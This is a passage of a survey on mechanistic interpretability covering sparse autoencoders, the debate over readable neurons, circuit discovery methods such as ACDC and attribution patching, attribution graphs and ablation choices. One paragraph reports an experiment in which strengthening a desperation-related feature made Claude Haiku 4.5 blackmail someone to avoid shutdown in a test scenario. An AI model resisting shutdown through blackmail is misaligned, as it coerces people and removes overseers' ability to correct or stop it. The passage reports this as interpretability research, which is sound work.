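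How much a description loses by ignoring weak activations depends on whether they affect what the model does. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are most accurate there. If so, a description of the strongest activations covers most of what the model uses, but it can still omit something rare and important. One neuron in their study responds mainly to Colorado and rarely to tornadoes, and for safety monitoring, a neuron's rare use might matter more than its common one.

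A plausible description may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to cases where SAEs and other standard methods gave plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scan study in which the usual analysis seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. Korznikov and colleagues, whom Chanin cites, found that SAEs with random features matched trained ones on automated description, probing and causal editing. A description score therefore means little unless researchers also report a random control's score on the same test.

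### Steering as a test

Passages that activate a feature show what it responds to. To find out what it does, researchers multiply its activation by a factor α and run the rest of the model. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, 2 doubles it, and a negative value reverses it.

Arora and colleagues did this with a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose automatically generated description was about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They asked the model 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In most of the questions, varying α between 0 and 2 for this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The description was based on what activates the neuron, while the experiment tested how the neuron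 affects the answer, so their agreement is evidence for the description.

Such agreement is not guaranteed. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner found two features that both activated when they asked a model for the colour of grass. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to imitate what the MLPs compute. Both had similar top examples, mostly code that mentions green, and both directly raised the scores of green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

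The researchers then looked at which later features each one feeds. The feature that had seemed inactive feeds features for hexadecimal colour codes. When they asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. A steering experiment that has no effect on one prompt, such as the question about grass, therefore can't show that a feature has no role.

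To see how common the problem is, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the right one. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With top examples alone, Claude scored 0.457, little better than chance. Adding a list of the words each feature directly promotes improved the score only to 0.446. Adding the later features each one connects to, instead of the words, gave 0.381, and all the information together gave 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because the features looked alike. Still, most automated describers rely mainly on top examples, which here gave Claude little help in identifying the feature that mattered.

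The same difficulty arises with features that matter for safety. The team tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of the features made it blackmail when strengthened. It was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it.

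### What sparse autoencoders have delivered

SAEs gave researchers readable units at a time when most neurons seemed unreadable, and a way to search for features without labelled examples. Their record on practical tasks is much weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations, even with little data, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data, where one might expect a good set of features to help. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that steering with SAE features worked less well than writing a prompt or subtracting average activations.

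Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. It found that a simple linear probe on the activations detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than SAEs did. The team published its negative results and made SAE research a lower priority.

In all these comparisons, the researchers already knew which property they wanted and had examples of it. This favours the simple methods, which need such examples. An SAE should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, but it is hard to build a benchmark for unexpected discoveries. The negative results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect or control known properties, but weaker evidence against using them to generate hypotheses.

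Benchmarks were supposed to show whether better SAEs would close the gap. SAEBench scores each one on eight measures, and Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on the usual indirect measures did not reliably bring better practical performance. Chanin, one of SAEBench's own developers, then audited six of its tests. Running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds showed how much of a score is noise:

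| Test | What it measures | Score | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets | whether five features are enough to classify text by a known property | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated description | whether a model can predict from a description when a feature activates | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether removing ten features takes an unwanted bias out of a probe | 0.174 | 0.031 |
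| Targeted probe perturbation | whether removing 50 features damages one probe but spares related ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation is so noisy that two runs must differ by almost as much as the entire score for the difference to be meaningful. When Chanin removed 500 features, scores on both this test and spurious correlation removal fell as the SAEs trained, as if training had made them worse.

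The synthetic model allowed a more direct check, because Chanin could build a perfect SAE from the true features. Spurious correlation removal ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for properties that the SAEs had room to represent. But it reached its ceiling too early, because using 16 features, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy even though their directions were still well short of the true ones. Automated description could not be checked this way because synthetic features have no meaning in words, and nobody has yet shown that its scores track how well an SAE matches the true features.

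Chanin advises researchers to stop using the two failed tests. SAEs improve mostly through small changes that each win some comparison, and the wider worry is that these comparisons are unreliable. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, three times each, and only seven of 34 measures showed a clear difference between the versions. Four of those seven only measure reconstruction. On several other measures, a different version won in each of the three repeats. Researchers who trained each version once would have found a best design every time, largely by chance. Some of the reported progress in SAE design is therefore probably noise, though the tests on real activations used mainly one small model, and the numbers may differ elsewhere.

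### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that neurons are readable after all, which would make much of this machinery unnecessary. Cammarata had earlier helped find some of the evidence that turned the field away from neurons.

Cammarata's essay reinterprets that evidence. The famous neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share. Cammarata also now says that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored a car feature for later recovery. When Cammarata retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Almost none had been interpretable in the original, which had looked like superposition.

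A neuron in a language model can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so Cammarata counts the two ends separately and calls them poles. Cammarata roughly estimates that in Qwen3-32B, around 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one job.

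Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends largely on which uses count as "related". Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last uses look unrelated in the trained network, but the training history makes the connection convincing. Without such a history, a generous reader could find a link between almost any two things. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid this problem by grouping a neuron's uses according to which other parts of the network activate it and which use its output. Most neurons had one group, or one that was far more important than the rest, though the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

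Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, studied what neurons output instead of what activates them. They used Anthropic's Jacobian lens to translate each neuron's fixed list of output weights into words. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure is a share of occasions rather than neurons, so a neuron could still mean different things at different times. Their "John" neuron looks polysemantic only from its inputs, and the automatic description by Choi and colleagues, which is based on those inputs, doesn't mention "John". The results suggest that some of the earlier evidence against treating neurons as interpretable units came from describing only their inputs.

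Another part of that evidence came from an unfair comparison. Before Cammarata's essay appeared, Arora and colleagues had pointed out that earlier studies compared SAE features with the MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. They used the neurons' activations instead. On a subject-verb agreement task, this gave explanations with about a hundredth as many parts as using the MLP's output. With a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, so neurons performed about as well as SAE features.

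The practical results for neurons are good but not spectacular. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. They detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models. Matching trained methods at steering counts in their favour because neurons need no extra training, but the detection result follows the same pattern as earlier results for SAEs.

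It is less clear whether the approach will stay manageable in larger models. Goodfire's test of removing weak neuron activations covered a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in prediction error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, falling from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the larger models have so many more neurons, the number a person would have to follow for each token rose about twentyfold.

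*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes other researchers' objections to the essay's larger claims. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

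These reactions came in October, before Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows published their measurements, so there is now more evidence that individual neurons are readable than "a hunch" suggests. The same summary gives no basis for Hilton's 0.01%. Being able to read individual neurons would not explain how they work together. For the single question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons, then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and steered each one. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but steering the "state" group did not change it. They judged that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

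## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

An accurate description of every feature would still not explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. For that, researchers need to find the circuit that produces the answer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that most earlier studies followed. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, and decide how finely to divide the model. They then run patching experiments until they have removed every part the behaviour does not need. If the result is unsatisfying, they start again with different prompts or smaller parts.

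The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John prompt is still the usual example, partly because later researchers use it to test their automatic methods.

### Choosing the behaviour, the prompts and the metric

The behaviour has to be narrow, because a vague one such as "writes good English" would involve most of the model. Wang and colleagues chose completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once in it, a task they called indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing name is the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Every inserted word was a single token, so the words of a template always lined up when they averaged activations.

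Each prompt also needs a partner that differs only in what the behaviour depends on. For IOI, the partner has the same grammar but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing singles out one answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice of partner largely defines the task. If the partner only replaced one name with a random one, the experiment would find the parts that tell the right name from a random name, rather than from the other name in the sentence.

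The metric turns the behaviour into one number. For IOI, this is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.56. The probability of "Mary" would be a worse choice because it also falls when "the" becomes more likely. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17, so researchers measure how much more probability it gives to valid endings than to invalid ones.

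### Patching one component at a time

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different input. The following numbers are invented. On the clean prompt, where John gives the drink, the score for Mary over John is 3.0. In the altered prompt Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is John, and the same score is −1.0. The researcher now runs the altered prompt again, but replaces one attention head's output at the last position with its output from the clean run. The later layers recompute as usual, and the score comes out at 1.8. The share of the effect that this head restores is

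(1.8 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.8 / 4.0 = 70%

A head that carries nothing relevant would leave the score at −1.0 and restore 0%. Repeating the experiment for all 144 heads shows where the relevant information is. The shares need not add up to 100%, because several heads may carry the same information or pass it along a chain.

Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, inserting an activation from the altered prompt into the clean run and measuring how far the score drops. Patching from the clean run into the altered one tests whether a head's information is enough to move the answer, while the reverse tests whether the answer depends on that information. Either test can give misleading results, and so can the choice of replacement value.

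Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including everything later heads do with its output. Wang and colleagues invented path patching to find out which head feeds which. They first record every head's output on both prompts. They rerun the original prompt with the sending head's output taken from the partner prompt and all other heads held at their original values. During this run, they record the input the receiving head would get. Finally, they run the original prompt again and replace only the receiving head's input with the recorded one. Any drop in the score is due to the direct connection between the two heads. Because a head computes its query, key and value separately, they could also tell which of the three the connection affects.

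### The 26 heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Job in the Mary and John prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | at "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | at the second "John", find the first one |
| Induction | 4 | at the second "John", find the word that followed the first one |
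| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | carry the news of the repetition to the last position and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | at the last position, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

Path patching to the logits first identified the three name movers. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The path patching experiment also revealed the two negative name movers. The researchers speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions,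 which would reduce the penalty in training for confident mistakes.

The next step back was to ask why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Patching the paths into their queries picked out the four S-inhibition heads, which attend from the final "to" mainly to the second "John". Without their normal output, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name is repeated, or where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences in which one signal was reversed or random, and found that the results roughly fit a simple formula:

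logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as +1 if it is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and a random name signal counts as 0. When both are reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model then favours "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Position has more than twice the effect of the name, so the heads mainly pass on a position in the sentence.

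That pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching these heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name's position differed lowered the score at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed what they did. Of the eight heads they labelled as backups, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two do something else. The researchers guess that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this.

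If this account is right and the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating Mary's name should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

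### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average when only circuit C is working, with the other heads replaced by their averages over the three-name prompts. The circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). For the IOI circuit, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

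All the MLPs stayed in place during this test. Wang and colleagues found that the model could still do the task after they removed any single MLP except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones together. The 26 heads therefore achieved the 87% together with MLPs whose contribution nobody had explained.

A faithful circuit can also miss half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for the same job and needs only one of them to succeed. Either one alone would be perfectly faithful. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that the circuit and the model respond alike to damage, so that for every set K of heads in the circuit,

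|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.

If K is the entire circuit that the researchers found, removing K leaves an empty circuit in the first term of the subtraction, while the full model still succeeds without K by using the other circuit. The large difference between the two terms shows that the researchers missed that other circuit.

Minimality guards against padding. For every head v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other heads for which

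|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

The set K is needed because some heads are redundant. Removing one name mover may change little while its copies still work, so its contribution is visible only after the copies are removed.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did less well on completeness. It looked complete when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging set by adding one head at a time, they found sets for which the circuit's score differed from the model's by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference.

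They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was about 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so a researcher who measured only faithfulness would have preferred it. But removing random sets of its heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues looked for connections by hand, running an experiment, inspecting the result and deciding what to patch next. Conmy and colleagues automated this part with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph, in which heads and MLPs are nodes and each connection from an earlier node to a later one is an edge. The user supplies prompts, their partners and a threshold τ. ACDC then works as follows:

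1. Start with the full graph, at the output.
2. Take one incoming edge and replace what passes along it with its value on the partner prompt.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's, using a standard measure called KL divergence. If the distance has grown by less than τ, delete the edge for good.
4. Go on to the next edge, and after the last one move to an earlier node.

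ACDC deletes more edges when τ is larger, leaving a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It also recovered all five component types in the published circuit.

ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers unless τ was very small. These heads make the right answer less likely, so they are hard to find with a method that keeps whatever helps a metric. The results also depended heavily on the metric and on the replacement values. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did badly when the replacement values were activations from partner prompts and perfectly when they were zeros.

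Testing edges individually is slow, and Nanda had proposed a shortcut called attribution patching. Instead of making each replacement, it estimates the result from the slope of the score. If a is a component's activation and L is the score,

estimated effect = (a on the partner prompt − a on the clean prompt) · ∂L/∂a

The last term, the gradient, lists how much L changes for a small change in each number in a. A backward pass, the calculation developers use in training, gives the gradients for every component at once. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the formula to edges and kept those with the largest estimated effects.

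The saving is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If each head can feed the output and every head in later layers, there are 9,648 connections. ACDC's count is higher because it includes MLPs and treats queries, keys and values separately.

| Method | What it measures | Model runs for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 144 heads | 146 (two to record activations, then one per head) |
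| ACDC | up to 9,648 connections | about 9,650 |
| Attribution patching | all heads or all connections | two forward and one backward |

### What the cheaper estimate loses

Attribution patching assumes that the score changes in a straight line as the activation moves from its clean value to its altered one. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an activation moves from 0 to 1 and the score follows the curve 3 − 2a + a². The score falls by 1, from 3 to 2. But the slope at the clean value is −2, so the estimated fall is 2, twice the true one.

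Syed and colleagues found errors of about this size. On a Python documentation-completion task, the estimates were on average about twice the real effects and explained only 27% of the variation in those effects (R² = 0.27). The method still matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. It only has to rank edges roughly correctly to pick out the most important ones. Syed and colleagues got even better results by running this lower-compute method first and then ACDC on the edges that remained.

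Estimates that are far too low do more harm, since they can hide a component. *AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) describes the method for models where patching every node exactly would take too much compute, and reports that it misses heads whose attention is saturated, meaning almost entirely on or off. If a head puts 1% of its attention on a token, raising that token's attention score by 4.6 increases its share to about 50%. The slope at 1% is so shallow that a straight line predicts less than 6%. How much this matters varies. In the experiments of *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a whole activation kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights stayed fixed, so changes in those weights accounted for little of the effect. Measuring effects with KL divergence causes a more basic failure. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when the model is unchanged, so its slope there is also zero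 and every component appears to have no effect.

The most popular remedy, called integrated gradients, is to measure the slope at several points along the way and average them. In the invented example, the slopes at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are −1.8, −1.4, −1.0, −0.6 and −0.2. Their average, −1.0, is exactly right. EAP-IG, the version for edges, usually takes five such steps, and the software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends it as the default.

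Newer corrections target the largest sources of error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) divides the error into a large part due to the curve's bend, which one extra calculation can estimate, and a smaller remainder. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in its GPT-2 experiments. A component's error on one set of prompts also predicted its error on another well, so measuring a few effects exactly can improve the other estimates.

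### Ranking the methods

Early comparisons treated the circuits that people had found as the right answers. As Conmy and colleagues acknowledged, those circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, instead tests whether a method's circuits work. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark defines faithfulness as

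f = (score of circuit − score with everything patched) / (score of full model − score with everything patched)

so 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the model. Since a larger circuit is usually more faithful, each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. MIB then calculates two summaries. CPR is the average of f across sizes, and higher is better. CMD is the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better. There is also a small model trained to contain a known circuit, for which a method can score up to 1 by ranking the true edges first.

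| Method | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen 2.5 0.5B | CMD, multiple choice in Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, stepping through inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, stepping through activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
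| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The learned mask comes from training one switch per edge to keep the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. EAP-IG with steps through the inputs was the best method on average across all tasks. The version that steps through activations was competitive, but it needs more runs because it treats each layer separately.

Oddly, exact patching did worse than its own approximation, and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. In the IOI circuit, for example, a head with a working backup looks unimportant when tested alone. But the learned mask accounts for many edges together, and it did not come first either.

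Outside teams improved on these results within months. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG through inputs. Another discarded edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others. This lowered CMD slightly on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

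A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits promoted the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Leaving out negative name movers, for example, would have this effect. Such circuits help identify the parts that promote a behaviour, but they do not describe the model well. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that a recent method, Matryoshka Attribution, got most of its CPR lead on MIB from such overshoot. On the paper's task-specific tests, the method had the highest CPR for faithfulness and the worst CMD. CMD is the more relevant metric for explaining what a model does.

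MIB's comparison did not include ACDC, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that the omission matters. At the circuit sizes ACDC chose, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2 to 15% of the accuracy of the study's four larger models, while ACDC's kept 79 to 99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. One likely reason is that ACDC tests each edge after the earlier deletions have taken effect, so it can detect when a backup has become essential. Results also vary by task. *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns a mask, matched the published IOI circuit better than ACDC did but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. No single method is safe to use alone, and for a small circuit ACDC may be worth the extra runs.

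All these methods return a list of heads or edges with scores, but not an explanation of what each one does, such as copying names or finding repetitions. Working that out still largely requires human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which tests whether agents can take it over.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are large components that each do many unrelated things, so even a perfect map of them is coarse. Anthropic's attribution graphs use features as nodes instead and trace them through a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time.

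The researchers first build a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

The replacement is far from perfect. In an 18-layer test model, it predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts, after the researchers had excluded those where the original was very confident or wrong. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that have no interpretation. They also fix the attention patterns at the values from the original run. The output then matches exactly, and the influence of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication:

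contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm prunes those with little influence on the output. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. A researcher then groups related features by hand.

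For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin", but "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give an answer that was not a capital. In the most direct test, they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If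 it had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced California's capital.

A second graph showed Haiku planning a rhyme before it began the line, though the researchers had expected it to pick one only on reaching the line's end. They asked it to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" plan, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

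These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces the graphs for open models, so others can now try the method. Ameisen and colleagues note that the same steps work with ordinary neurons, and Arora and colleagues later used neurons to trace the Dallas question.

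### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission is how attention patterns form. The method fixes these patterns, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends at "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but omits the step in which a head finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. On multiple-choice questions, the graph omits how the model recognised the right option.

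The IOI circuit would probably present the same problem. Half of its heads steer the name movers' attention towards "Mary", and a graph with fixed attention would take the result of that steering as given. Wang and colleagues' analysis has nearly the opposite gap, because it explains the attention heads but not the MLPs.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer about someone it knows little about, a researcher has to know what turned those features off, but the features don't appear in the graph unless someone thinks to add them. Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers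 could not trace why the model refused.

Finally, the replacement model can produce the same output as the original model through a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The discrepancies then grew substantially from layer to layer. A short link in a graph is therefore much better supported than a long chain, and the most convincing evidence for either is an experiment on the original model.

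## Testing whether an explanation is true

An experiment on the original model supports an explanation only if the result could have counted against it. After forty patching experiments, a researcher can almost always think of an account that fits all forty, but predicting the result of the forty-first is much harder. Wang and colleagues, for example, correctly predicted from their circuit that repeating Mary's name would confuse the model.

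An explanation can fit one kind of experiment and still fail to predict the results of another. For example, patching might show that a particular layer matters when a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Hase and colleagues found that the layer where patching locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit, although one would expect the two to match. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites this result as a warning about successful interventions in general.

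### What replaces the missing activation

Ablation can mean three different experiments. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts, and resampling replaces it with the component's output on another prompt chosen at random. These experiments can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

Suppose a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false, and later parts of the model treat 4 as neutral. Other parts of the model contribute 0.5 to the score for the right answer. The neuron adds its activation's distance from 4 if the activation is on the correct side of 4, and subtracts that distance if it is on the wrong side.

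| Replacement | Score on true statements | Score on false statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Zero | −3.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Mean (4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Resampled (3 or 5) | 1.5 or −0.5 | 1.5 or −0.5 | 50% |

When measured by accuracy, the results of mean ablation suggest that the model doesn't need the neuron, while those of zero ablation and resampling suggest that it does. A researcher who tried zero ablation on false statements alone would see the score triple and might conclude that the neuron makes the model worse at the task. The score triples because zero is further from neutral than any value the neuron normally takes, so it acts as very strong evidence that the statement is false, rather than as an absence of information. The choice of metric matters too, because all three methods lower the average score from 1.5 to 0.5 even though their effects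 on accuracy differ.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe this problem in neurons from four real language models. They treat every replacement as a dose, λ, of the neuron's signal. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the value from a matching prompt with the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint of the two values, and Δ is the partner prompt's value minus the original, then inserting the value v gives

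λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

For the invented neuron, zero ablation gives a dose of −4 on a true statement and +4 on a false one. The dose depends on the prompt, even though the researcher describes the experiment simply as removing the neuron.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model ignores the output entirely, which they could test by inserting huge numbers. Resampling tests this claim directly because it replaces the output with a value from a random other prompt, which has the usual properties of the component's output but no connection to the current prompt. Mean ablation is closer to a test of whether the rest of the model can work without the information. Both tests are reasonable, but readers can't tell which one was run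 if a paper reports only that "ablation had no effect."

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) audited the simplest version of the experiment, setting one head of GPT-2 small to zero. It concludes that researchers need to check that their code removes the head's contribution and that the metric has room to fall, because removing even a vital head cannot lower accuracy that is already at its floor. They also need to compare the head with random heads and with others from the same layer, on data they did not use to select it. The model has 144 heads, and the largest of 144 noisy effects will look impressive even if none of the heads matters.

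### Self-repair

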